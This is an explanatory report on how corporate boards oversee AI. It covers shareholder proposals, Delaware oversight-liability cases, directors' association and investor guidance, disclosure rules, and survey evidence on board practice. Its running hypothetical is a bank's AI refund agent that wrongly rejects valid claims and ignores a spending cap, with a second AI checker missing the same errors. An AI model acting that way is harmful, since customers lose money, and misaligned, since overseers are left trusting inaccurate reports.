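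AI proposals are rare. Wenger counted 29 proposals about technology in the 2025 season, nine of them explicitly about companies' use of AI. Wenger treats those nine as a sign of investors' concern, but there were also nine in 2024. According to ISS, most AI proposals go to large technology and e-commerce companies, and a particular focus is data centres, including their energy use, cost and effect on the climate. Replies to those proposals reveal little about what directors think AI systems themselves might do.

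Meta's 2025 ballot had several AI proposals, including one for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI and another for a report on the risks of deepfakes in online child exploitation. Wenger found that several of the proposals won high support from shareholders unaffiliated with the company, but this didn't show in the overall results because Meta has a class of shares with extra votes. For example, if insiders at a hypothetical company hold 60% of the votes and oppose a proposal, the published result is only 20% support even when half of the remaining votes are in favor.

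Lockheed had no shareholder proposals about AI. Wenger suggests that good disclosure may have satisfied its shareholders before they filed any. But campaigners also tend to target famous technology companies, so a lack of proposals doesn't prove that a company's oversight is good.

The number of shareholder proposals fell in 2026. *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* (Mbom and Huang, 2026) reports that early in 2025, the SEC made it easier for companies to get its staff's agreement to leave a proposal out of the proxy statement. That November, the agency cut back on answering such requests, so companies had to judge the risk of a lawsuit or bad publicity themselves. Henderson and Smith count about 300 proposals that went to a vote at S&P 500 companies in 2026, down 18% from 2025 and 43% from 2024. Freshfields' *Trends and updates from the 2026 proxy season* (2026) reports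 that proposals on social issues fell from 311 to 179, while those on governance rose from 244 to 322.

Environmental and social proposals that reached a vote at S&P 500 companies averaged 15% support. Shareholders may oppose a proposal because they dislike its wording or think another report would waste money, so a low vote doesn't show that they trust the board on the subject.

Shareholders can also vote against the directors who oversee AI, but they rarely do. Chairs of audit, risk and technology committees averaged 97% support in 2026, compared with 92% for chairs of nominating and governance committees. Directors who lose a vote can still keep their seats. Of the 63 nominees at American companies who failed to win a majority in Glass Lewis's 2026 count, only four have left their boards.

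## What law, investors and director associations ask of boards

Shareholders rarely vote directors out over poor oversight, but they can sue them. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide how much oversight the law requires. Investors, insurers, regulators and directors' associations also have expectations of boards. Most of these reward a company for keeping records or publishing statements, and few test whether its safeguards work.

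### The duty of oversight

Delaware's rule comes from a lawsuit in which shareholders of Caremark, a health care company, sued its directors for failing to supervise employees. Caremark paid doctors under consulting and research contracts, and some of those doctors prescribed its products or referred patients to it. US law forbids payments meant to win referrals of patients in government health programmes. Prosecutors charged the company in 1994, and it pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in total.

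Judge Allen wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system they consider adequate. Under a 1963 ruling, directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run "a corporate system of espionage". Allen thought this no longer excused a board for having no system. But he left the level of detail to directors and accepted that even a sensible system would miss some violations.

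Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in 2006, in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors can breach it by completely failing to set up any reporting system or controls, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. In either case, shareholders must show bad faith, which means that directors knew they were neglecting their duties and weren't just careless. The ruling also classed a breach as disloyalty, so company charters can't protect directors from such claims, though they often protect them from paying for careless mistakes, as The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains.

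Suppose the invented bank's AI refund agent is illegally rejecting valid claims. Directors might be liable if they had never arranged for any report on how the bank treats customers, or if they read about the rejections and did nothing. They would probably not be liable if they read the reports and believed managers' assurances that a fix was coming, even if those assurances turned out to be wrong.

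Shareholders bring these claims on the company's behalf. Because the board normally decides whether the company sues, shareholders must first give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of directors could judge the claim impartially. Most of the important rulings come from this early stage, when the court assumes that the specific allegations are true, so the directors may have done nothing wrong even if a claim survives.

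*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best known oversight claim to survive a motion to dismiss. It concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular reports on it and no schedule for discussing it. Managers had received warnings, but the minutes didn't show that they told the board. The directors replied that Blue Bell followed federal food rules, had safety manuals, commissioned audits and heard from managers about operations. Delaware's Supreme Court held that none of this amounted to a system for the board itself to monitor food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that sold little except ice cream.

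In March 2026, the case became the first oversight claim to go to trial. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although their testimony about how warnings reached the board had surprised the judge.

Boeing's directors have faced the same kind of claim twice, with opposite results. *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) followed two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The judge treated aircraft safety as mission critical and let most of the claims against the directors proceed, because shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash and then ignored the warning it gave. The directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*.

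In January 2024, a panel blew out of another Boeing aircraft in flight because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again. By then, the board had set up an aerospace safety committee and received far more information about safety (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026)). The shareholders used that information against the directors. They spent 95 pages of their complaint on three years of board reports and presentations, arguing that the board had ignored dozens of warnings in them.

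The same judge dismissed the case in August 2026, finding that the reports showed directors doing their job and that some of the supposed warnings had nothing to do with the panel (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). The board had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, who represented Boeing in the case, welcome the ruling in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* and quote the judge's agreement with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is".

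Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. One post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance is titled *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, which suggests that directors now face less risk. Larkin and colleagues instead describe a court applying the traditional standard. Their reading seems more accurate, since Boeing's board now had the committee and regular reports that Blue Bell's had lacked. If the judge had ruled the other way, directors would have had a reason to ask for fewer reports.

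A record of process helps directors show that they met the duty. In *Marchand*, the court said it was examining whether the board had tried to set up a system, not how well the system worked. Quarterly reports on refund errors would therefore help protect the bank's directors even if the software ignored the $50 cap.

### Is AI mission critical?

By mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*), so lawyers argue by analogy from earlier cases. *AI in the Boardroom*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, tells directors that they have a duty to set up and monitor AI governance, particularly where AI is a mission-critical risk. That wording doesn't specify which companies face such a risk. A company that makes only self-driving cars closely resembles the ice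 cream maker Blue Bell, because customers can die if its one product fails, but a distillery whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails does not.

The bank is a harder case because it sells banking, not AI, so its directors could argue that the refund agent is an ordinary business tool. But a court might focus more on what the agent did than on the technology. Regions Bank paid $141 million over illegal overdraft charges, plus a $50 million penalty. A Delaware judge let a claim against its directors proceed because an earlier complaint had allegedly alerted them to the practice (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*). If an AI agent kept customers' money illegally, it's hard to see why the directors would deserve more leniency than if employees had done it.

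Delaware lets directors decide how much business risk to take, but not whether the company obeys the law. *Marchand* cites an earlier case in which the court dismissed a claim against Citigroup's directors even though the bank had lost billions of dollars on risky mortgages. The refund agent could create both business and legal risks, because rejecting valid claims may break consumer law, while paying fraudsters mostly just loses money for the bank that uses it.

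The claims that survive tend to involve heavily regulated activities. Besides food, aircraft and overdrafts, they include a case about drug regulation at the pharmaceutical company Teligent (Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). AI has fewer specific rules. The law firm Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* contrasts it with accounting, where regulations specify which committees and policies boards need. Directors who meet those requirements can be fairly confident that no court will accuse them of doing nothing. Because AI has no equivalent, Akin Gump advises boards to oversee AI risk across the whole company instead of relying on scattered oversight lower down.

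The advice is sensible, and *Marchand* supports it wherever AI affects a central legal obligation. But no court has said that AI in general is mission critical, and law firms that advise boards benefit from a broad reading of the duty. The duty is also poorly suited to misalignment. It protects the company and its shareholders, so shareholders would have little to sue over if an AI system harmed the public without breaking the law or damaging the company.

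AI could also change what directors are expected to know. Jørgensen and Heide suggest that courts may come to judge directors on what they could have learned from AI tools. Investors might well judge them that way, but Delaware's courts would have to change their test, because it requires more than carelessness, and a director who could have known something and didn't has been careless at worst.

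A more immediate difficulty is that companies increasingly use AI to monitor their own compliance, as *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes. If the bank used a second AI system to check the refund agent and it missed the same errors, the board would receive reassuring reports. Directors who relied on those reports in good faith would probably not be liable, and customers would still have lost money. Bongiorno and colleagues add that companies often can't see why an AI system made a decision, which makes it harder to monitor the system or investigate incidents.

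Managers may face claims too. In a case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that company officers also have oversight duties within their own areas, though Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that this extension is still debated. The officers' duty could matter more for AI than the directors' duty, because the bank's chief risk officer is much more likely than any director to learn early that the refund agent is misbehaving.

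### Lawsuits about AI so far

Shareholders have begun suing directors over AI, mostly in federal court and mostly about copyright. In April 2026, an Adobe shareholder sued 14 current and former directors and officers over SlimLM, a family of small language models. The complaint alleges that Adobe trained the models on a dataset containing hundreds of thousands of pirated books and that the defendants knew (The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit*, 2026). It seeks governance reforms and damages for the company.

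A similar suit in August named Apple's leaders, the fifth of its kind after suits against executives of Nvidia, Microsoft and Adobe, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026). The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) in the Apple case adds a claim that Apple collected people's voice recordings without the written consent that Illinois law requires.

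These suits allege that directors knew about illegal conduct and permitted it, which differs from failing to set up a reporting system. If the shareholders proved this, it would be strong evidence of what the boards believed, but so far they have only alleged it. The Adobe and Apple complaints both accuse the defendants of following an "ask forgiveness not approval" model, and the shared wording suggests that the lawyers worked from a template more than from inside knowledge of either board.

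Other cases have less to do with overseeing AI. A June 2025 suit accused Apple's leaders of overstating how soon the company would improve its Siri assistant (Bloomberg Law's *Apple Investor Sues Cook, Others, Over Siri AI Upgrade Delay*, 2025). In 2024, a Delaware judge dismissed a claim that a telecommunications company had failed to stop its parent from pooling customer data to train AI. The shareholder hadn't shown that the board couldn't consider the claim itself (Law360's *Delaware Vice Chancellor*, 2024). None of these cases involves an AI system that malfunctioned in use, so the law remains untested on the failures that matter most for the refund agent.

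### What directors' associations recommend

Guidance from directors' associations can go further than the law because it is voluntary. Three documents show how differently the associations approach AI: NACD's 2024 Blue Ribbon Commission report on technology leadership in the boardroom, the Australian Institute of Company Directors' 2024 guide to AI governance, and a 2025 paper by the UK's Institute of Directors. The last column of the table is an interpretation, since none of the documents states a view of AI risk so briefly.

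| Association | Some of its instructions to boards | Where it seems to think the danger lies |
|---|---|---|
| NACD (US) | Decide which technology decisions belong to the board and which to managers. Choose metrics for overseeing technology. Assess directors' own technology skills. Set aside meeting time for open-ended discussion. | Boards that understand technology too poorly to guide strategy or challenge managers |
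| Australian Institute of Company Directors | Make named people accountable for AI. Find out where the organisation uses it. Assess its effects on the people it touches. Monitor systems and report on them. | AI spreading through an organisation without anyone in charge, and harming customers or staff |
| Institute of Directors (UK) | Audit which AI systems are in use and what they do. Give an ethics committee the power to veto. Test systems and withdraw any that prove biased or harmful. | Particular systems that do damage and that somebody must be able to stop |

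NACD's instructions mostly concern the board itself, such as training directors and holding regular discussions. A bank could follow all of them and never look at the refund agent. The Australian guide would at least lead the bank to find the agent and ask how it affects customers.

The British paper is the most direct about limiting deployment. If the bank's ethics committee had a real veto, it could block the launch after a failed fraud test, even if the head of customer service objected. But a committee that gets blamed for failures and gets no credit for useful products may block too much. A company can also create the committee, give it a veto on paper and never let it use it.

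All three documents mainly ask boards to follow procedures. The Institute of Directors comes closest to asking for a working safeguard, because withdrawing a harmful system changes what happens to customers. None of the associations checks whether boards follow its guidance, and whether boards that follow such guidance spend more on oversight is a separate question.

### What investors and insurers expect

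Glass Lewis added AI to its US voting guidelines for 2025. It wants companies that develop or use AI to have strong internal frameworks for it, including ethical considerations, and to disclose how the board oversees them. But it generally won't recommend a vote against directors over AI unless poor oversight has led to material harm to shareholders, so a lack of safeguards alone usually wouldn't lead to one.

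ISS has a broader rule that also applies mainly after something has gone wrong. Under it, ISS may recommend voting against directors after any material failure of risk oversight. Glass Lewis's influence may fade, because it announced in October 2025 that from 2027 it would stop offering a single standard set of voting recommendations and instead help each client vote according to the client's own views.

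Some large investors set expectations in advance. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund and owns shares in thousands of companies, published its view on responsible AI in 2023. The fund asks boards to take responsibility for AI and know enough to oversee it. It also asks companies to be open about how they use AI, to be able to explain how their systems work, and to manage the risks with proper human oversight. The last request is for controls, but an outside investor mostly has to rely on what a company discloses or says in meetings, so the fund's expectations probably affect disclosure more than anything else.

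Insurers have a more direct interest in working controls, because they pay when controls fail. Their response so far includes trying to avoid covering AI at all. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' cover. It would exclude claims arising from almost any use or development of AI, as well as claims over statements about AI or inadequate AI policies.

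The D&O Diary expects lawsuits about privacy, discrimination and other AI harms to lead to claims against directors, as copyright suits already have. If so, directors whose insurance excludes AI could have no cover for failures in almost any part of the business.

A blanket exclusion does little to reward good safeguards, because a bank that tests its refund agent every week loses the same cover as a bank that never tests it. The exclusion might frighten directors into taking notice, or it might just lead the company to switch insurers. It would work better if an insurer offered cover only when the bank showed evidence that the $50 cap works and that staff can switch the agent off, and charged more if the evidence was weak. That would give the bank a financial reason to maintain the controls, provided the insurer checked more than a questionnaire.

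### Disclosure rules and proposals

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on behalf of investors, recommended requiring companies to disclose what they mean by "artificial intelligence", how their board oversees it, if at all, and its material effects on their operations and customers. The definitions alone would help, because studies of AI disclosures differ so much in what they count.

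Atkins was unenthusiastic about the recommendation, arguing that existing rules already require companies to disclose what is material and that the SEC should resist writing detailed requirements for every new development. He has a point, since companies would probably fill a special AI section with the same cautious boilerplate they use for risk factors. But under a materiality rule, each company's lawyers decide whether AI oversight is worth describing, and few have chosen to say much. The SEC has since proposed reducing what companies must report, so the recommendation seems unlikely to become a rule soon.

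Britain has gone further with Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code, which applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026. A board must review its company's controls every year and state in the annual report whether the material ones were working effectively on the balance sheet date. If any were not, it must describe them and what the company is doing about them. The Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the code, lists new technologies such as AI among the areas that material controls could cover.

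Of the instruments described here, Provision 29 comes closest to rewarding a control that works. If a British version of the bank treated the $50 cap as a material control, its directors would want someone to test the cap before they signed a statement about it.

The bank would decide which controls are material, however, and a cap on small refunds might not qualify. The provision doesn't require an outside auditor to check the statement, and a company can depart from the provision if it explains why. The date is another weakness, because a control that failed in June but worked on 31 December would count as effective, though the board should still describe how it monitored controls during the year. Most companies will make their first statements in 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how specific the statements will be.

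The main international disclosure scheme for AI developers comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Developers can volunteer to answer a questionnaire about how they follow the group's code of conduct, and the OECD publishes their answers. The framework is now in version 2.0. In the first version, launched in February 2025, companies reported how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, respond to incidents and organise their governance. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among them.

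Developers answer the same questions under the framework, so readers can compare their answers. This is difficult when each company designs its own document. But the developers write their own answers and nobody audits them, so a detailed account of a weak safeguard could look better than a short account of a strong one.

### Paperwork and accountability

Critics could fairly say that all this mostly produces paperwork. Even in the original Caremark settlement, the directors paid nothing. The settlement required a compliance committee that would meet at least four times a year, and Allen was not very impressed, because the board already had a committee doing that job. A modern board could similarly respond to AI by producing reports and minutes that would help the directors in court but wouldn't stop the refund agent from rejecting a valid claim.

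Boeing's history partly supports the objection, since its reformed system of committees and reports didn't stop workers from leaving out the bolts. But no reporting system could catch every such mistake, and the same records contained a decision to slow production. That decision changed what the company did, and outsiders might never have connected it to safety without the board's documents.

Shareholders can also use a company's records to hold directors to account. Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect these records before suing, though a 2025 amendment limits most requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Blue Bell's shareholders used its records to argue that the board had not regularly discussed food safety. Keeping no records is also risky for directors. In the 2021 Boeing case, the court said that if evidence in the directors' favour was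 missing from the documents the company produced, it could reasonably infer that the evidence did not exist (Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight*, 2021).

The reply is strongest when records contain facts that could embarrass someone. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, make sure problems reach them and get fixed, and keep records made at the time that show directors engaging with those risks. For the refund agent, useful records would include the error rate, the fraud test results, who asked for a delay and how managers responded. Lawyers who draft minutes with a future lawsuit in mind may prefer to leave much of that out.

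## Whether board concern predicts investment in oversight

Board minutes written with a lawsuit in mind may not record what directors feared or what they asked for. A study of many companies could still show whether boards that worry more about AI go on to oversee it more closely. Most surveys count worried boards and active boards separately, so readers can't tell whether the worried boards are the active ones. Cybersecurity researchers have studied a similar question with data on thousands of companies, and their answer depended on how they compared the companies.

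### What a sound test needs

A good study would measure how worried directors are before the company adopts a safeguard such as an audit, since an audit that uncovers a problem can make directors worry.

The study would also need to measure the safeguard separately from the belief. A director who is asked about both and likes to seem conscientious may claim to be very worried and exaggerate how much the board does. At the invented bank, internal auditors, a regulator or the team that tests the refund agent could report more reliably which safeguards are in place.

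Finally, the study should compare each company with itself over time. A bank has more regulators and a larger risk department than a distillery, so it will probably have both a more worried board and more audits, even if neither affects the other. An increase in the bank's AI audits after its board becomes more worried would be better evidence that concern affects oversight.

Researchers can do this with a panel regression. A panel is a dataset that follows the same companies for several years, and the regression estimates how much the chance of an audit changes with the board's worry when other things stay constant. A simple version is:

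Audit(i, t) = β × Worry(i, t − 1) + γ × Size(i, t − 1) + α(i) + δ(t) + ε(i, t)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| i and t | The company and the year |
| Audit(i, t) | 1 if company i audits its AI systems in year t, and 0 if it doesn't |
| Worry(i, t − 1) | 1 if the company's board was worried about AI the year before, and 0 if it wasn't |
| β | How much the chance of an audit changes when the board is worried, which is what the study wants to know |
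| Size(i, t − 1) | The company's size the year before |
| γ | How much the chance of an audit changes with size |
| α(i) | Everything about company i that stays the same throughout the study, such as its industry |
| δ(t) | Anything that affects all the companies in year t, such as a new AI model in the news |
| ε(i, t) | Everything else that affects whether company i audits its AI that year |

If β were 0.10, a company would be ten percentage points more likely to audit its AI in the year after its board became worried, after adjusting for its size and the general trend. Adjusting for the trend matters because worry and oversight have both risen at many companies since 2022, so they would otherwise appear linked even if directors' worry had no effect.

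The term α(i), which economists call a company fixed effect, removes constant differences between companies. It also means that only boards that start or stop worrying during the study contribute directly to the estimate of β. If nearly every board already worries about AI, a study that starts now may find few such boards.

The regression can't remove every confounder. If the bank hires a new chief risk officer who alarms the directors one year and orders an audit the next, β will overstate the effect of the directors' worry, because the officer would have ordered the audit anyway.

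### How a false link can appear

Simply comparing companies with worried boards to those without can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 large companies have worried boards, as do 20 of 100 small ones, and that 60% of large companies and 20% of small ones audit their AI, whatever their boards think. Overall, 52% of companies with worried boards would audit their AI, compared with 28% of the others, but only because worried boards are more common at large companies.

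| | Large companies that audit | Small companies that audit | All companies that audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried boards | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| Unworried boards | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

Board concern about AI has no effect on whether companies audit their AI. Companies with worried boards are almost twice as likely to do so, a gap of 24 percentage points, but only because most of them are large, and large companies audit more. The gap disappears when large companies are compared only with large ones, and small with small.

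A panel regression would also find no effect here. If the boards of ten of the small companies became worried the next year, about two of those companies would be auditing their AI before the change and about two after it.

Confounding can hide a real effect too. Directors may worry most at companies with the weakest controls. If their worry leads those companies to improve, they might only catch up with the rest, and a single-year comparison would show no difference.

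Glass Lewis figures for the S&P 100, summarised by the Society for Corporate Governance (2026), allow a rough comparison among very large companies. They imply that 52% of the companies that disclosed board oversight of AI also disclosed a policy, compared with 37% of those that didn't.

The 15-point gap fits the idea that board oversight leads to policies, but with only 100 companies it could easily be due to chance. Neither figure measures how concerned boards are, and both come from companies' own documents, so a company that writes a lot about AI is likely to score on both.

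### What boards say they have done

In its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), NACD asked directors of US public companies, and some people who support their boards, which of 13 activities their board had performed to oversee AI. 146 people answered. The numbers of respondents in the table are calculated from NACD's published percentages.

| Activity | Share | Respondents |
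|---|---|---|
| Set aside time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% | 91 |
| Asked managers how AI could affect future workforce needs | 53% | 77 |
| Assessed risks associated with AI | 49% | 72 |
| Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% | 53 |
| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | 27% | 40 |
| Conducted an audit to find out where the company uses AI | 23% | 33 |
| Set up an AI education plan for directors | 18% | 26 |
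| Approved an annual budget for AI projects | 9% | 13 |
| Established metrics for managers' reports | 6% | 9 |
| Set up a technology committee to oversee AI | 6% | 9 |

The most common activities only take up meeting time, while most of those that need money or continuing work are among the least common. Because the same people answered about every activity, the figures also give the minimum number of respondents whose boards did one activity without another. Of the 91 respondents whose boards set aside time for AI, at least 82 had boards that had not established metrics. Of the 72 whose boards had assessed AI risks, at least 39 had boards that had not audited where the company uses AI.

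This is some of the most direct evidence that attention to AI often doesn't lead to further oversight, at least not quickly. It is hard to assess risk well without knowing which AI systems the company has. But NACD asked what the board had done, and managers may have listed the AI systems or chosen metrics on their own. The bank's risk committee, for example, could receive refund error rates every quarter without having asked for them.

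The survey also includes little about investment. Its only item on money is about the budget for AI projects, which could pay for the refund agent without paying anyone to test it.

NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2025) reached a similar conclusion under the heading "Board Focus Improves While Governance Practices Lag". The next annual survey, of 192 respondents, concentrated on strategy, risk and human capital (NACD, 2026). NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) reported that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI, other new technologies and the resulting workforce changes would affect their plans for hiring and developing staff. This does not show a fall from the 53% who had asked managers about workforce needs in 2025, because reviewing those effects takes more work than asking a question.

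Diligent found even less formal oversight than NACD. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) reports that 22% of public company directors in Diligent's September 2025 survey said their board had adopted formal policies on AI governance or oversight. Another 60% said their board had discussed the subject or planned to. Some of those boards have probably adopted policies since, but boards can discuss policies for a long time without adopting any, and the 60% includes boards that only planned to discuss the subject.

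More recent evidence comes from a regular survey of audit committee members by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents American audit firms. In the survey's previous edition, 35% of respondents called AI governance a priority, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Accounting Today's *Audit committees eye cybersecurity, risk management*. The share who said the audit committee had primary oversight of AI governance rose from 14% to 20%, while 58% said the full board did. The share who didn't know who oversaw it fell from 17% to 6%.

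Deloitte's newest *Audit Committee Practices Report* (5th edition) drew almost 250 responses, according to *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, September 2026). AI governance had become one of the committees' top three priorities, but 82% of respondents described their oversight of it as "emerging or limited". 70% said that skill in technology, including AI, would most improve their committee.

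Outside auditors report the same difficulty. Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI* reports that 57% of audit partners, who lead the outside audits of companies' accounts, named AI governance among the biggest challenges for audit committees, with cybersecurity second at 51%. Audit partners observe several committees, but their firms also sell advice on AI.

The 82% figure shows that making AI a priority doesn't quickly produce mature oversight. Priorities may still matter, because the committees that care most about AI could be the ones in the remaining 18%. Deloitte and the CAQ could test this by comparing oversight in committees that rank AI highly with oversight in the others, and better still by surveying the same committees again next year.

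### The rules boards set for themselves

Directors depend on managers for most safeguards, but they can make rules about their own use of AI, which would cost almost nothing and need no engineers. If a bank director pastes a confidential paper on refund fraud into a public chatbot, the board, rather than the technology department, is responsible for any lack of a policy.

Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed corporate secretaries, lawyers and other governance staff in March and April 2026. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports that 51% of the 72 public companies that answered had no policy, guidance or governance practice specifically for directors' use of AI. It also reports that 28% had guidance on security, confidentiality or legal privilege for board materials, and 8% had expectations about checking AI outputs.

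These rules correspond to two of the worries that directors chose most often in PwC's survey: data risks and overreliance on AI. PwC surveyed different people, so we can't tell whether the directors who worry are the ones whose boards lack these rules. But unless the two groups are very different, many directors who worry about data leaks sit on boards that have given them no guidance on avoiding them.

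Some boards may think they don't need rules for their own use of AI. In the Deloitte survey, 47% of public companies did not expressly support using AI in board work, and a policy for all employees might also cover directors. But directors use it anyway. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82% of 104 US public company directors, surveyed with Diligent, had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board books or other meeting materials.

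In the same survey, 54% of respondents said their company had no guidance on directors' use of AI, and 6% reported a formal policy specific to the board. The share reporting no guidance was nearly the same in both surveys, although the respondents were directors in one and mostly their staff in the other.

Directors may not know how well the existing rules work. While 49% had heard of board members using public AI tools for board work, 96% knew of no case of someone putting board materials into an unapproved tool. Both could be true, since a director can ask a public chatbot to explain a technical term without giving it anything confidential. Staff often can't check, and in Deloitte's survey 71% were unsure whether directors had used AI for tasks such as summarising papers or preparing questions.

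Large companies didn't do noticeably better. Among those worth more than $10 billion, 41% had no specific measures against directors using unapproved tools, compared with 29% of medium-sized companies. Only 34 large and 24 medium-sized companies answered, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if resources were the main obstacle, large companies would probably be ahead.

This test is narrow because a board could be careless with its own chatbots and still pay for excellent checks on the refund agent. The result still counts against the idea that concern about AI readily leads to safeguards, because here directors have the authority and the means to act.

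### What boards do about missing expertise

Boards have responded more readily to their lack of knowledge, mostly in the easiest way. In Deloitte's survey, 77% of public companies said managers had briefed or taught the board about AI at meetings in the previous six months, and 26% had brought in outside experts. Only 14% had considered AI expertise when recruiting directors, and 4% had made competence in AI part of evaluating the board, its committees or its directors.

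Six months is a short time to recruit a director, so the 14% may understate what boards intend. But PwC found a similar reluctance to act among the 55% of directors who thought someone on their board should be replaced. Of those who answered a follow-up question, only 36% said their board considered skill gaps when planning its succession.

More expertise might not lead to more oversight. Tufford and colleagues warn that other directors may defer to a specialist instead of checking for themselves. At the bank, ten directors might stop asking about the refund agent because the eleventh once ran a machine learning team.

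Tufford and colleagues also cite a more encouraging 2025 study by Hasija and others on lead independent directors, who often run meetings of a company's outside directors. Companies had less misconduct when this director combined expertise, independence, motivation and enough time for the job. The study measures what companies did, which is an improvement on counting biographies. However, general misconduct is only loosely related to AI safeguards, and well-run companies may simply attract well-qualified directors.

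Corporate Board Member's survey shows how hard it is to tell what committees contribute. Among directors on a dedicated risk committee, 63% expected AI to have one of its greatest effects on the board's discussions of risk and compliance over the next year, compared with 31% of other directors. Serving on the committee may make directors more alert to AI, but Corporate Board Member points out that companies with risk committees may also be larger, more complex or more heavily regulated. The published percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 19 risk committee members.

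### Who is responsible below the board

A board that wants more oversight needs someone to carry it out. IANS, a security research firm, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm, surveyed 514 chief information security officers and asked them who was primarily accountable for AI governance at their company. Between 15% and 19% of those at small, medium-sized and large companies said no single executive was (Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*).

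IBM's finding that 98% had assigned responsibility doesn't necessarily contradict this, since a company can divide the job among several people without making anyone accountable for all of it.

Where one executive is accountable, the job title depends heavily on company size. It is most often the security chief (26%) at companies with revenue below $1 billion, the chief information officer (38%) at those with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion, and a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) at larger ones. The choice could affect what the board hears. A security chief would probably look first for intruders, while a head of AI might have a bonus that depends on deploying agents.

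Board committees on AI ethics or responsible AI are much rarer than accountable executives. Among companies with revenue of $10 billion or more, 21% (about 15 of the 73 surveyed) had fully set up such a committee, compared with 9% of smaller companies. Between 43% and 48% had no plans for one. A researcher who ignored company size could easily mistake its effect for the effect of board concern.

Companies' existing management structures could mislead researchers in the same way. *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (2024) uses a method that is useful here, comparing companies that appointed an AI executive with companies that never did. It examines 48,882 company-years of US data, where a company-year is one company followed for one year. Its results fit the argument that a company's response to AI depends partly on the executive roles it already has.

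The panel is large but contains only 70 first appointments, about one for every 700 company-years, so it has few examples of a new safeguard. The paper doesn't measure what boards believed, but adding a measure of their worry to a panel like this would come close to testing whether concern predicts investment in oversight.

### Talking about AI and making money from it

A survey by Protiviti and BoardProspects, a recruitment network for directors, found an association between how often boards discuss AI and the returns their companies report from it. The survey covered 772 directors and senior executives around the world in late 2025. Overall, 26% said their board discusses AI at every meeting. The figure was 63% at companies reporting high returns on AI and 13% at those reporting low returns (Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026)).

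Protiviti presents this as evidence that boards which make AI a standing agenda item are "significantly more likely to achieve strong returns". The correlation is large, but success could just as easily lead boards to discuss AI more. A company that earns a lot from AI has more to discuss, and its managers will be happy to show the board the results.

The percentages can also make success look more common than it is among boards that discuss AI at every meeting, because they show the share of high-return companies whose boards do this. If a tenth of all companies had high returns, only about a quarter of the boards that discuss AI at every meeting would be at a high-return company.

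More importantly, the finding is about financial returns. A board could discuss the refund agent's returns at every meeting without learning that some of that money came from wrongly rejected claims.

The survey question closest to safety was about confidence. In high-return companies, 93% were confident in their strategy for responsible AI, compared with 42% in low-return ones. But the gap was even wider for confidence in integrating AI into their operations, at 95% compared with 33%. People whose AI projects are making money may feel confident about everything to do with AI. Nobody checked whether the confident companies tested their systems more or had fewer failures.

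### The nearest tested comparison: cybersecurity

Cybersecurity offers better evidence because researchers have measured both board oversight and actual failures. But they mostly use committees as a sign of a board's attention, so they don't measure belief directly either.

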